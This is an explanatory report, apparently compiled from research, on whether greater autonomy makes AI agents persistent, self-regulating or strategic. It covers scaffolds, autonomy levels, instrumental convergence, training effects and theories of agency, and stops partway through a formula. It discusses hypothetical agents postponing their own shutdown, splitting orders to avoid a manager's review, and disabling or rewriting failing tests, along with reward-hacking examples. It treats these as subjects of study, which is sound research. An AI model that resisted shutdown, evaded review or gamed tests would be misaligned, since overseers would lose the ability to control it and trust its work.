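# Does greater autonomy in AI systems produce self-regulation or goal-directed behaviour?

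## What autonomy, goal pursuit and self-regulation mean

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools and runs in a loop, so that it can take a series of actions instead of returning a single answer. Companies sell agents that write and test code, browse the web, fill in forms and run office workflows, and users increasingly let them work without approving each step. An agent that works alone for hours may continue its task despite many errors, check its own results, or do things its user would not have allowed. This behaviour could come from the model's training, its instructions or the software around it, rather than from the agent's autonomy.

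Inconsistent terminology makes the question harder to answer. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement over the word "agent" back to its first use in computer science in the 1970s, and the leading companies still define it differently. OpenAI's definition emphasises doing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasises a model directing its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent score autonomy and goal-directed behaviour as separate dimensions, so a system can score high on one and low on the other.

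### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text, so it relies on the software around it, called the scaffold, to open files and run programs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the scaffold works in OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools the model may request, rules on when to ask for permission, the folder it is working in, and finally the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". If it is a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call. That message may report that the work is done or ask the user a question.

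Codex resends the conversation at every step, so the agent's working memory is the text in the prompt. The context window, the most text a model can process in one call, limits how long that text can grow. When it fills up, the scaffold replaces the older material with a summary. Anthropic warns in its documentation for developers who build agents on its Claude models that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost at this step. It advises putting lasting rules in a file that the scaffold inserts with every request. An agent can therefore lose track of its goal because the summary left it out.

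The same documentation describes one task from start to finish. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in the file auth.ts.

1. The model requests the test command. The scaffold runs it and returns three failures.
2. The model requests the source file and the test file, and the scaffold returns their contents.
3. The model requests an edit to the source file and then a second run of the tests. All three pass.
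4. The model writes a short message reporting the fix. It contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

A person could have intervened in this run, but nobody did. The developer can require a person's approval before the scaffold runs a command, approve some tools in advance, or bypass the approval prompts. The developer can also cap the number of turns, and a cap of two would have ended this run before the edit. If a person refuses a tool call, the model receives the refusal as text and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

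Even this small run looks purposeful, because the agent worked towards passing tests and checked its work before finishing. But the scaffold can supply both habits, so the run doesn't show how much of this behaviour comes from the model. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a command that lets the user set a finishing condition, such as a performance score of 90 for a web page. Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model checks whether the condition is met and, if not, sends the agent back to work, up to a cap on attempts. The command makes the agent look far more persistent without changing the underlying model. Checking can also come from written instructions, such as the guide's sample file that tells the agent to open an edited page, click the new control and look for errors before reporting success.

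### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They treat it as a decision separate from the agent's capabilities, and sort agents into five levels by the role that remains for the user. Their example is a user who wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. They keep the request, model, tools and computer the same at every level to show that only the user's role has to change.

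| Level | User's role | What happens with the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research; the agent suggests search terms, summaries and code along the way |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent share a plan and split the work; the user can take over any part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user about sources and directions; the user can request changes |
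| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone except when it needs a password, hits a blocker or wants a decision confirmed |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read the activity log or press an emergency off-switch |

Autonomy in this sense differs from agency, which Feng and colleagues define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and which varies with an agent's tools. Their example is an agent that runs continuously in the background, working through large volumes of sums unsupervised, but whose only tool is a calculator. It has a lot of autonomy and very little agency. An agent with many tools that stops to ask for feedback has a lot of agency but less autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, similarly distinguish autonomy from "efficacy", the ability to affect an environment, and point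 out that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and setting. If an agent deletes a database, the deletion is evidence of what the agent can do, but how autonomous it was depends on whether anyone had to approve the command.

A single product can span several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents, relying mostly on public documentation. It placed ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4. It placed HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, at levels 1 to 3 while a customer was designing an agent and at level 5 once automatic triggers started that agent. A level therefore describes a configuration at a given moment, so a model has no single level of autonomy.

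An older objection challenges the whole idea of levels of autonomy. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) supports a US Defense Science Board task force that urged the Department of Defense to stop debating them. A mission consists of many functions, often running at the same time, and people and machines may divide each one differently. This seems right as a criticism of giving a product one score, but it has less force against using the levels as settings in an experiment, where the task stays the same and only the user's role changes.

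*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring autonomy by reading the scaffold's code, without running the agent. This is cheap and safe, but the score combines oversight with impact, and impact is closer to what Feng and colleagues mean by agency. Code alone also can't show how often an agent will consult its user.

### Left alone, able to work alone, choosing goals

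People call an agent "autonomous" when nobody supervises it, when it can manage without help, or when it picks its own goals. Bradshaw and colleagues call the first two self-directedness and self-sufficiency, and use NASA's early Mars rovers to show that a machine can have more of the second than the first. The rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, but a failure would have cost so much that a large team of engineers managed them closely from Earth. The opposite mistake is to leave a machine unsupervised in a situation it can't handle.

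Even careful authors sometimes confuse an agent's ability to work alone with its designers' decision to let it. Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent's level of autonomy by running it without help, then adding user involvement step by step until it passes some threshold of success. An agent that passes unaided counts as level 5. This tests whether the agent can work alone, which their own definition distinguishes from whether its designers let it do so.

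Choosing goals is a further step, distinct from choosing the means to reach them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes an experiment with three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In the first, the user orders the hacking. In the second, the user asks only for money and the system chooses hacking as the way to get it. In the third, the system chooses both the goal and the method. Developers build commercial agents to work as in the second version, where the user names an outcome and the agent works out the steps. About 160 people each read one version and rated how far the system had caused the harm. The average rating was 62 out of 100 when the user ordered the hacking, 80 when the system chose the means and 78 when it also chose the goal. The last two did not differ significantly. Readers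 of an alarming story evidently make little distinction between choosing a method and choosing a goal, which is a reason to be careful with press accounts of agents that "decided" to do something.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an agent is autonomous only if nobody retains authority over it, wherever its goals came from. On that view, an agent whose owner can still revoke its task is a delegate, however long it runs unattended. The definition may suit questions of responsibility, but it is less useful for studying behaviour because it puts a closely watched agent and an unwatched one in the same class if both have owners who can revoke their tasks. For studying cause and effect, the relevant sense of autonomy is running unsupervised, because a designer or user can switch that on and off. Staufer and colleagues use the word this way, to mean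 automation without a person in the loop, and expressly not "independent volition".

### Four properties and how to recognise them

**Goal-directedness** is the tendency to use available abilities and resources to reach a given goal. An agent that fails may have lacked the ability, so failure alone is weak evidence of low goal-directedness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore tests capability before judging behaviour. An agent shows goal-directedness when it performs a step the goal requires, having shown elsewhere that it can. If the agent in the auth.ts example could read files but guessed at a fix without opening any, it would fall short in goal-directedness. Formal measures quantify the gap between what an agent does and what its abilities would allow.

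**Goal persistence** means continuing toward a goal through obstacles, setbacks and distractions. An agent shows it when its actions after an error or interruption still serve the original task. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) lists it separately from independent operation, defined as proceeding on reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking for clarification. An agent can persist toward its goal and still consult its user every few minutes. The paper also includes adaptation in persistence, so the agent has to change its approach when the first one fails. It is probably better to leave adaptation out, because an agent that sends the same broken command forty times is persistent even though it doesn't adapt. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes testing adaptation by itself, by planting errors in the output of an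 agent's tools and seeing whether the agent repeats the failed call or switches strategy.

**Self-regulation** is monitoring one's own conduct against a standard and adjusting it. In control theory, the basic mechanism is to compare the perceived state with a reference value, then act on the environment to reduce the difference. *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders* describes this mechanism in human behaviour. For language models, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides the process into monitoring, such as estimating uncertainty or progress, and control, which is using the estimate to switch strategy, check a result, ask for help or stop. Self-regulation requires both, and Upreti and colleagues note that models may have usable signals of their own reliability and still fail to act on them. A good sign of self-regulation is that an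 agent given a task with no solution stops and reports the problem without being told to check for one. Because stopping can be a form of self-regulation, the term differs from self-maintenance, which is acting to keep oneself in existence.

**Strategic behaviour** is conduct that depends on its expected consequences for a goal, including how others will respond. The closest test in Upreti and colleagues separates agents that repeat an action from agents that revise their plan after feedback, but it doesn't cover how others will respond. To test that, an experimenter would change only how someone else will react. Suppose an agent has to buy equipment and learns that a manager reviews every order above $1,000. If it splits one large order into several small ones, but places a single order when there is no such review, its conduct depends on the manager's expected response.

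A system can easily have some of these properties without the others. A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and acts on the difference, all day, with no supervision. It regulates and persists, but it has no strategy because it has no model of what the people in the house will do. An agent given a finishing condition that it cannot meet continues until it reaches the cap, whereas an agent that regulated itself well would report early that the target was out of reach. In this case, more persistence means worse self-regulation, so it would be wrong to treat more hours of unattended work as a sign of good self-management.

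### Three ways autonomy could be linked to these traits

If unsupervised agents turn out to be more persistent, self-correcting or strategic than supervised ones, autonomy might have created the difference, because an agent with no one to ask has to settle matters that it would otherwise have passed to its user. Part of the difference would follow from how autonomy is defined. Feng and colleagues describe level 5 agents as working on an obstacle until they resolve it or find a way round it, and an agent that cannot contact its user can hardly do otherwise. Removing the user also prevents the agent from asking for help, which is one of the main forms of self-regulation.

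Autonomy might instead reveal traits that training had already produced and supervision had hidden. Boddy and Joseph lean towards this view when they call deception and resistance to shutdown ordinary consequences of current training methods.

The causation could also run in the other direction, with people granting autonomy because an agent already regulates itself or pursues goals. Bradshaw and colleagues say that designers normally improve a machine's self-sufficiency until people trust it to run without control. If people leave agents alone because they check their work, a survey of autonomous agents will find this checking even if autonomy didn't cause it.

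Running a model in a loop does not change its parameters, the numbers set during training, so within a single run autonomy can change behaviour only through the text the model receives and the actions it can take. A more lasting change would require notes that carry over between sessions, or further training on records of unsupervised runs.

The fixed model, tools and request in Feng and colleagues' example offer a template for telling these readings apart. An experimenter would keep all of that constant and assign the user's role at random. Random assignment removes the effect of trust, so if a difference seen in everyday use disappears, people had been granting autonomy to agents that already had the trait. If the difference survives, the next step is to record what the agent proposes as well as what it carries out, which is possible because a scaffold can intercept each tool call before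 it runs. Say the agent tries to disable a failing test in 5 of every 100 opportunities, whether or not a person has to approve the call. Autonomy has then only let through what was there all along. If the rate climbs to 20 in 100 once approvals end, autonomy has changed the conduct itself. (Counting per opportunity matters, since unsupervised runs tend to be longer and contain more of them.)

Even that result would be ambiguous, because training may have instilled a habit of behaving well only under supervision. Comparing differently trained models at the same levels of autonomy would help. If the rate rises with autonomy in some models but not in others, autonomy is triggering a disposition that came from training. The experimenter would also have to separate the effect of the agent's actual freedom from the effect of what it reads about that freedom. When a user changes the approval setting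 in Codex, the scaffold enforces different rules and also gives the model a new message about the change, so a simple before-and-after comparison would vary both.

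## Theoretical arguments for and against

Theorists had reasons to expect machines to protect themselves and gather resources long before anyone could test an agent at different levels of autonomy. In a simple case, a company leaves an agent to convert its old records to a new format overnight. The server it runs on will shut down at midnight, two hours before the work can finish. The agent's instructions don't cover this situation, but it has access to the shutdown schedule. It could let the shutdown happen, save its progress for someone to resume, message an employee, or postpone the shutdown.

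### Instrumental convergence

An agent that converts records and an agent that trades shares both do better if they stay switched on and have enough computing power. Staying on is then an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because people can have an instrumental reason to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

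Bostrom's version comes to four premises.

1. The agent has a final goal, one it pursues for its own sake, which extends into the future, and it chooses actions by how well they serve that goal.
2. Certain things, including continued operation and extra resources, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
3. The agent is intelligent enough to recognise this.
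4. Getting these things costs the agent less than they are worth to it.

Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents will probably pursue instrumental goals such as self-preservation, even if they place no value on their own survival. For example, if an agent's goal is to finish a conversion overnight and a scheduled shutdown would prevent that, the agent has a reason to postpone the shutdown, which takes one command. Bostrom adds that a program can run as many copies, so the survival of one copy may matter little as long as the goal carries over. If the agent can save its work and a new run will finish it in time, the agent has almost no reason under this argument to postpone the shutdown.

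A small decision problem shows why the claim about a wide range of goals is plausible. An agent stands in a hallway with two doors. One door switches it off for good. The other leads to a room with two workbenches, A and B, where the agent can settle at either bench but can't go back. Suppose the three possible endings are worth 3, 2 and 1 points in some order, and the agent always chooses the best one. There are six ways to assign the points.

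| Off | Bench A | Bench B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room, take A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room, take B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the room, take A |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the room, take B |

Switching off is best in two of the six cases. With nine benches in the room, it would be best in only one case in ten. This is because the room contains more places where the highest score might turn up, not because anyone has given the agent a wish to survive.

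Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2021, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains and then criticises. Turner and colleagues compare positions by their "power":

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the value of the best course of action from position s, and subtracting R(s), the reward for already being there, leaves only future rewards. E is the average over the possible ways of assigning rewards. γ, a number below 1, shrinks rewards more the later they arrive, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the hallway problem, the off state has a power of 2, the average of 3, 2 and 1. The entrance to the room, if it is worth nothing itself, has a power of about 2.67, because the better bench is worth 3 in four of the six cases and 2 in the other two.

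The theorem applies to two positions when the futures available from one include a relabelled copy of the futures available from the other. Across all the ways of shuffling rewards among the states, the position with more options has the greater power at least as often as the other does. A companion theorem shows that, under similar conditions, moving towards the larger set of options is usually the best action. Permanent shutdown is a single state that leads only to itself, so an agent with a randomly shuffled reward will usually do better by avoiding it.

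Every row of the table assumes an agent that ranks the endings consistently and chooses the one it ranks highest. Autonomy does not give an agent that ranking. An agent with no stable preference between finishing the job and obeying the schedule will still do something at midnight if the company stops approving its commands, but the theorem gives no way to predict what.

Omohundro tried to explain where consistency would come from. In a talk on the paper, he said that almost every sufficiently powerful system would converge on one architecture through learning and self-improvement. On this account, as systems that already seek goals improve themselves, they clarify those goals and come to act more like rational economic agents. This explanation depends on self-modification, and an agent converting records overnight does not modify its own parameters.

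Consistency also becomes harder as agents become more sophisticated. Shea's *Representation and Agency* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants both food and social status, and holds back at a buffet because friends are watching. A person who traded these off differently from one minute to the next would undermine both aims. The overnight agent could fail in the same way, by postponing the shutdown to finish the conversion and then deleting half-converted files to save disk space. Shea concludes that engineers will have to build unity of purpose into agents through architecture or training.

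Autonomy matters because it changes which actions an agent can take. If an employee has to approve every command, the employee may reject an agent's attempt to postpone its shutdown and look more closely at the agent. Without the employee, the same command works. Bostrom warns that an agent may cooperate only because cooperation serves its goal, and stop when its circumstances change. Greater autonomy could therefore bring out strategic behaviour, but only in an agent that already has a goal such behaviour would serve.

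### Thorstad's objections and a reply

Thorstad's main objection to Bostrom's thesis is that it conflates what would help an agent with what the agent will do. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may likewise forgo something useful when pursuing it would conflict with its other goals. A prediction of catastrophe requires the further claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

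Thorstad thinks the theorem doesn't close this gap because it counts ways of shuffling rewards, and training doesn't produce values by shuffling. Suppose someone values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions creates many more shuffles in which a crime has the highest value, but doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. If training is even reasonably good at teaching an agent to accept shutdown, the number of other values it might have had doesn't matter.

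Thorstad makes the same criticism with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the off switch with a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. With ten such states and two workbenches, the highest score falls in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve, so by the theorem's reasoning most agents would enter and stay. Either people can contain dangerous agents this easily, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting states separately, which made shutdown look unattractive.

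The step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from people is weaker still. Thorstad points out that Turner and colleagues offer it as a conjecture. The philosopher Gallow tested instrumental convergence by asking what an agent with randomly selected desires would do, and also found some tendency to keep options open. But Thorstad reports that Gallow argues disempowering humans could close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

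In the best reply to the power-seeking argument, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formalises the claim that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney finds at least some truth in the claim but doubts that it predicts much, partly because an agent's options do not always have a clear ranking. Even this weaker version is enough for the question here, because an agent that postpones a shutdown without permission has acted strategically, and its owner would object, even though it threatens nobody's survival.

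The modest version also doesn't depend on counting shuffles. If the agent's goal is to finish tonight and the shutdown would prevent that, this goal alone gives it a reason to postpone the shutdown. Whether it acts on that reason depends on what else it values, such as keeping to the company's schedule, and how strongly. This is Thorstad's point about the bank. The disagreement is then about what training has produced.

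Thorstad is optimistic about that, and reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about agents, because the model was answering a question, with no tools and no unfinished task, and the proposal was monstrous. Postponing a shutdown by two hours is far less serious, and an agent could easily treat it as part of doing the job well.

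### Training as a common cause

Reinforcement learning gives a model practice at tasks and adjusts its parameters according to the results. For an agent, one attempt may consist of hundreds of tool calls with a single score at the end, such as whether a program passes its tests. In the simplest method, the change to the parameters is proportional to

(r − b) × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where r is the score of this attempt and b is the average score. The term π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model takes action aₜ given the text sₜ in front of it, and ∇ marks the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. An attempt that beats the average therefore makes all of its actions more likely, including whatever the agent did after something went wrong.

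Recovering from errors matters more on longer tasks. Suppose each step carries a 1% chance of an error that ruins the attempt unless the agent repairs it. Over 50 steps, an agent that never repairs errors succeeds 61% of the time, and an agent that repairs nine in ten succeeds 95% of the time. Over 200 steps, the figures are 13% and 82%. Training on longer tasks therefore more strongly favours agents that keep going and fix their errors, even if no developer intends to make them persistent.

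The same pressure may discourage agents from asking for help. If no one can reply in an automated training environment, an agent gains nothing by stopping to ask a question. Usually no one approves each step there either, so the agent may have formed its habits while working unattended and be less used to working in a supervised office.

On this account, autonomy and persistence rise together because training on long tasks increases both. Agents trained this way learn to recover from errors. They also learn to finish long tasks, which makes people willing to let them work unsupervised.

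Developers choose the reward but can't fully control which tendency it produces. Thorstad collects examples from simple systems. Designers rewarded one agent for seeing few dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, started collecting keys for their own sake and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. A third learned to chop trees as fast as possible where there were many, then cleared the forest in new surroundings.

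Something similar could happen with persistence. If every training task had a solution, an agent would have earned the same scores whether it learned to "keep trying until the tests pass" or to "keep trying while there is a reasonable chance of success". The two habits lead to different behaviour only when the agent faces a task with no solution, where the first may lead it to rewrite the tests.

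Thorstad replies that broad training reduces such mistakes, and that any current language model can explain why it is foolish to hoard keys and ignore chests. Broad training probably helps, but an agent can explain a mistake and still make it, so researchers test goal-directedness separately from ability.

The training argument can also account for self-regulation, since a developer could reward an agent for stopping early and reporting that a task is impossible. But outsiders seldom know in detail what a developer rewarded, so they can attribute almost any behaviour to training after the fact. Researchers can use the argument to predict behaviour only if they vary the training or know what it contained before testing the agent.

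Persistent behaviour also doesn't show that training has given an agent a goal in Bostrom's sense. The agent may just have many habits that look purposeful in familiar situations. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on the system to test whether it has a mechanism that stores and stabilises a goal or only appears to have a goal. For example, if someone blocks the agent's usual route to finishing the records, a stored goal should lead it to other routes that it has never practised.

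### Norms that come from staying alive

Another tradition in biology and cognitive science defines autonomy much more strictly. It counts a system as autonomous only if the system acts by standards that arise from its own need to keep existing.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked on an early form of the idea in the 1940s and 1950s. An animal has to keep variables such as body temperature within limits to survive. Ashby built the homeostat, a machine of four linked units. Whenever a variable left its range, the machine switched its internal settings at random until the variable returned. The homeostat regulated itself, but Ashby had chosen the range, and failure had no consequences for the machine.

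In the 1970s, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described a property the homeostat lacked, self-production, which they named autopoiesis. A living cell makes the membrane that encloses it, and the membrane holds together the chemistry that makes the membrane. Sugar is good for the cell because this process would stop without it, and no outside observer has to decide that it is good. Ezequiel Di Paolo added in 2005 that self-production alone gives only an all-or-nothing standard, alive or dead. For things to go better or worse for an organism, it must also detect that it is drifting towards its limits and act before it reaches them.

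Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde drew on this work in 2009 to define agency. Under their definition, an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity (individuality), drive its interactions with them more than they do (interactional asymmetry), and regulate those interactions by its own norms (normativity).

The overnight agent does badly on this test whether or not anyone supervises it. The company's server maintains the agent's files and processes whatever the agent does, so the agent lacks the required kind of individuality. It partly meets the asymmetry condition because it chooses its own commands, but someone else's request started the run, and the scaffold calls the model at every step. Its standards of success come from the request and from training. A bacterium dies if it fails to find sugar, whereas the server keeps running if the agent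 ruins the conversion, and the loop ends if the agent succeeds. Letting an agent work without approvals doesn't make its survival depend on its success. Some experimenters have come closer to creating that dependence, in projects such as OpenLife, by giving agents no task or making them earn their survival.

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, ask two questions that help to place AI systems on this scale: can the system evaluate its own behaviour, and do the criteria come from the system itself? They answer no to both for supervised learning, in which a model learns to match labels that people supply. They also answer no to both for language models, which in their account imitate human text and depend on outside signals of whether an output is good. They think reinforcement learning comes closer because the agent learns from the results of its own actions,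 though it still lacks important elements.

Their conclusion about language models seems too broad for current agents, since developers now also train many of these agents by reinforcement on their own attempts at tasks. This training strengthens the case that agents have some ability to evaluate, but the criteria still come from the developer, who writes the reward.

The self-maintenance standard is coherent, but adopting it as the meaning of "autonomy" settles the report's causal question by definition, because a system must regulate itself to qualify. A system's failure to meet the standard is also weak evidence about how it will behave. An agent whose norms all come from other people may still keep working for hours or postpone its own shutdown.

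### Purposes imposed from outside

The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that AI agents have purposes, but not purposes of their own. *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (Shea, 2026) summarises the argument of "Agency, AI, and acting for a purpose of the agent's own", a paper in the journal *Mind & Language*. Animals and AI agents both have purposes, while rocks and glaciers have only effects. In the natural world, purposes arise "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour". Shea holds that current AI systems lack this synergy, so their purposes come from outside, even when they start pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. Shea does not attribute the difference to living tissue. Shea sees tiny hints of AI systems moving towards having purposes of their own, and thinks people still have the opportunity to develop them as powerful tools instead.

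The claim about unwanted goals is the hardest to accept, and the agent with the bucket is a good test of it. The agent covered its head because its designers had rewarded it for seeing few dry tomatoes. Nobody wanted it to do this, but the designers had still imposed the purpose, without understanding what they were imposing. Shea's description seems right in this case, because an unintended purpose can still be external rather than the agent's own.

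The case of the agent that hoarded keys is less clear. Its designers wanted it to open chests, and collecting keys became a goal only because keys had usually led to chests during training. Someone could still call the goal external because the designers set up the training. But people also get their goals from processes they did not choose, including evolution and upbringing, so by that standard few human goals would be people's own. *Autoreflection* (2026) cites a tradition in developmental psychology, going back to Lev Vygotsky, according to which children acquire a sense of "I" because others name them, address them and hold them accountable.

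The difference must therefore lie partly in what a goal does for the system that has it. On one account, from the self-maintenance tradition, pursuing a goal helps sustain the system. Hunger makes an animal look for food, and the food keeps it alive to get hungry again. This loop can coexist with outside purposes. Breeders shaped the sheepdog for their own ends, but it still eats to stay alive. Converting records creates no such loop for an agent, because the finished records do nothing to sustain it.

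Commercial selection complicates the contrast. Developers keep and extend models that complete tasks well, so success at pursuing goals helps a model's dispositions survive into later versions. For now, this selection depends on what people judge useful to them, and the agent does little to sustain it. The argument that an AI system's purposes come from outside it would weaken if agents began to pay for their own computing or influence their own training.

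Tom Cochrane, another philosopher, goes further in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). Cochrane accepts that agents develop complex and unexpected sub-goals but argues that these mean nothing apart from the aims that humans set, just as running past a defender means nothing without the aim of scoring. Even if Cochrane is right about what sub-goals mean, pursuing them can still cause harm, as when an agent breaks into a server as a step towards its user's aim.

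Shea's distinction has the same limit. Bostrom's argument requires an agent to have a final goal, but the goal can come from anywhere, so an agent with a wholly imposed purpose could have as much reason to postpone its shutdown as one with a purpose of its own. Shea's account matters more for the ethical treatment of AI systems, and for deciding which kinds to build, than for predicting what an unsupervised agent will do.

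### Agency in the scaffold or in the model

In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) divide agency into goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. Engineered workflows outside the model supply these in an "agentic" system, whereas they arise internally in an "agentive" one. Xing and colleagues count only the second kind as genuine agency, and they propose a design for it that would break goals into smaller ones, test plans in a separately trained model of the world, and learn to regulate itself. Deng, introducing the paper online, wrote that better agents come from "models that can harness themselves".

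OpenClaw, a community-built agent framework, is an extreme example of the agentic kind. According to *Autoreflection*, it keeps an agent's identity, memory and personality in text files that anyone with access can edit, including IDENTITY.md, which describes how the agent appears to the world. Any language model can run on the same files. An OpenClaw agent that returns to the same project every morning seems to have a lasting commitment, but the commitment may consist of a few lines of text that the scaffold inserts into each prompt.

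Whether something is "inside" a system depends on where one draws the system's boundary. OpenClaw's memory is external if the system is the language model alone, but if the system also includes the model's files, the memory is internal and the agent edits itself. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that judgements of agency always depend on choices such as where to draw the boundary and what counts as meaningful pursuit of a goal.

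The same problem affects *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), which holds that an agent acts partly on triggers generated within itself. A timer that wakes a model every hour counts as an internal trigger only if the timer is part of the agent.

An experimenter can avoid much of this dispute by running a different model with the same OpenClaw files, then running the original model with different files. If persistence stays with the files, it came from the scaffold, and if it stays with the model, it came from training. The result holds wherever one draws the boundary, although some traits will depend on the combination of model and files.

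Moving a trait into the model would not make the trait the agent's own in Shea's sense. A developer who trains a model to check its work puts self-regulation inside the model but also chooses the standard for the check. Developers can probably move many functions of today's scaffolds into models this way, which would make agents more agentive without giving them more freedom.

The proposal's learning component bears most directly on autonomy. Downes (2026) quotes Xing and colleagues calling for an agent that "updates its parameters θ based on deployment experience" and also trains on situations it has imagined. Every unsupervised run would train such an agent, so autonomy could lastingly change its dispositions, which a single run with fixed parameters cannot do.

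### What the views predict

These views differ on what should happen when the same agent is given more freedom. The table includes the simplest view, that autonomy itself creates the traits.

| View | Prediction when approvals end | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy creates the traits | Persistence, self-regulation or strategic behaviour increases in agents generally, whatever their training | No change, or a change only in models with particular training |
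| Instrumental convergence | Agents protect themselves and gather resources more often, where doing so helps a goal they consistently pursue | Agents resist a harmless shutdown as often as one that would stop their work |
| Training as a common cause | Each model keeps the habits its training rewarded, so models differ more from one another than each does across levels of freedom | Differently trained models all change in the same way |
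| Self-maintenance and Shea | Agents may behave differently but gain no purposes of their own | Agents develop goals that sustain them and that no request, reward or design explains |
| Agency supplied by scaffolds | Current agents change little unless the scaffold also changes | The traits stay with the model when someone replaces the scaffold |

Some of the predictions are compatible. Training could supply a consistent goal, which could then give an agent a reason to protect itself once no one is watching. Shea could also be right about the source of that goal. The sharper conflict is between acting for consequences and acting from habit, and changing the overnight case would show which the agent is doing. Researchers could tell the agent on some nights that another run will finish the conversion on time, and on other nights that the shutdown will ruin it. An agent that acts for consequences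 should leave the schedule alone on the first kind of night, while one that has merely learned to keep itself running should postpone the shutdown on both. Researchers have begun to run tests of this kind on whether consequences drive an agent's behaviour.

The views also differ on what an agent would do without a task. Under instrumental convergence, an agent with no records to convert and no other goal has no reason to protect itself. A trained habit of working might still lead it to invent a project, probably one resembling its training tasks. Shea and self-maintenance theorists would count that project as the agent's own only if it helped to sustain the agent. Anyone who thinks that freedom itself creates goals should expect projects to appear even in models whose training never rewarded starting one.

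## Tests of how fully a model pursues an assigned goal

An agent that converts 600 of 1,000 records may be unable to read the other 400, or may be able to read them all but stop early. A test that counts converted records gives a score of 60% in both cases, although only the agent that stopped early falls short in goal-directedness. The argument from instrumental convergence depends on goal-directedness as well as ability, because an agent that readily gives up on a task has little reason to postpone a shutdown to finish that task.

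### Inferring a goal from behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this idea with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much an observer's predictions improve when they assume that the system pursues a particular goal.

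In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese either to its left or to its right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer with no idea of the mouse's goal can only give each direction a probability of one half. An observer who assumes that it wants the cheese can do better. To work out how much better, MacDermott and colleagues give getting the cheese a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of −1. They then imagine a family of agents that pursue this utility with different degrees of skill and otherwise behave as randomly as possible ("entropy" is a measure of randomness). For a single decision, each imaginary agent chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). It chooses at random when β is 0 and almost always goes to the cheese when β is large. MEG uses whichever of these agents best predicts the real behaviour:

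MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(action | observation) − log(1/n))]

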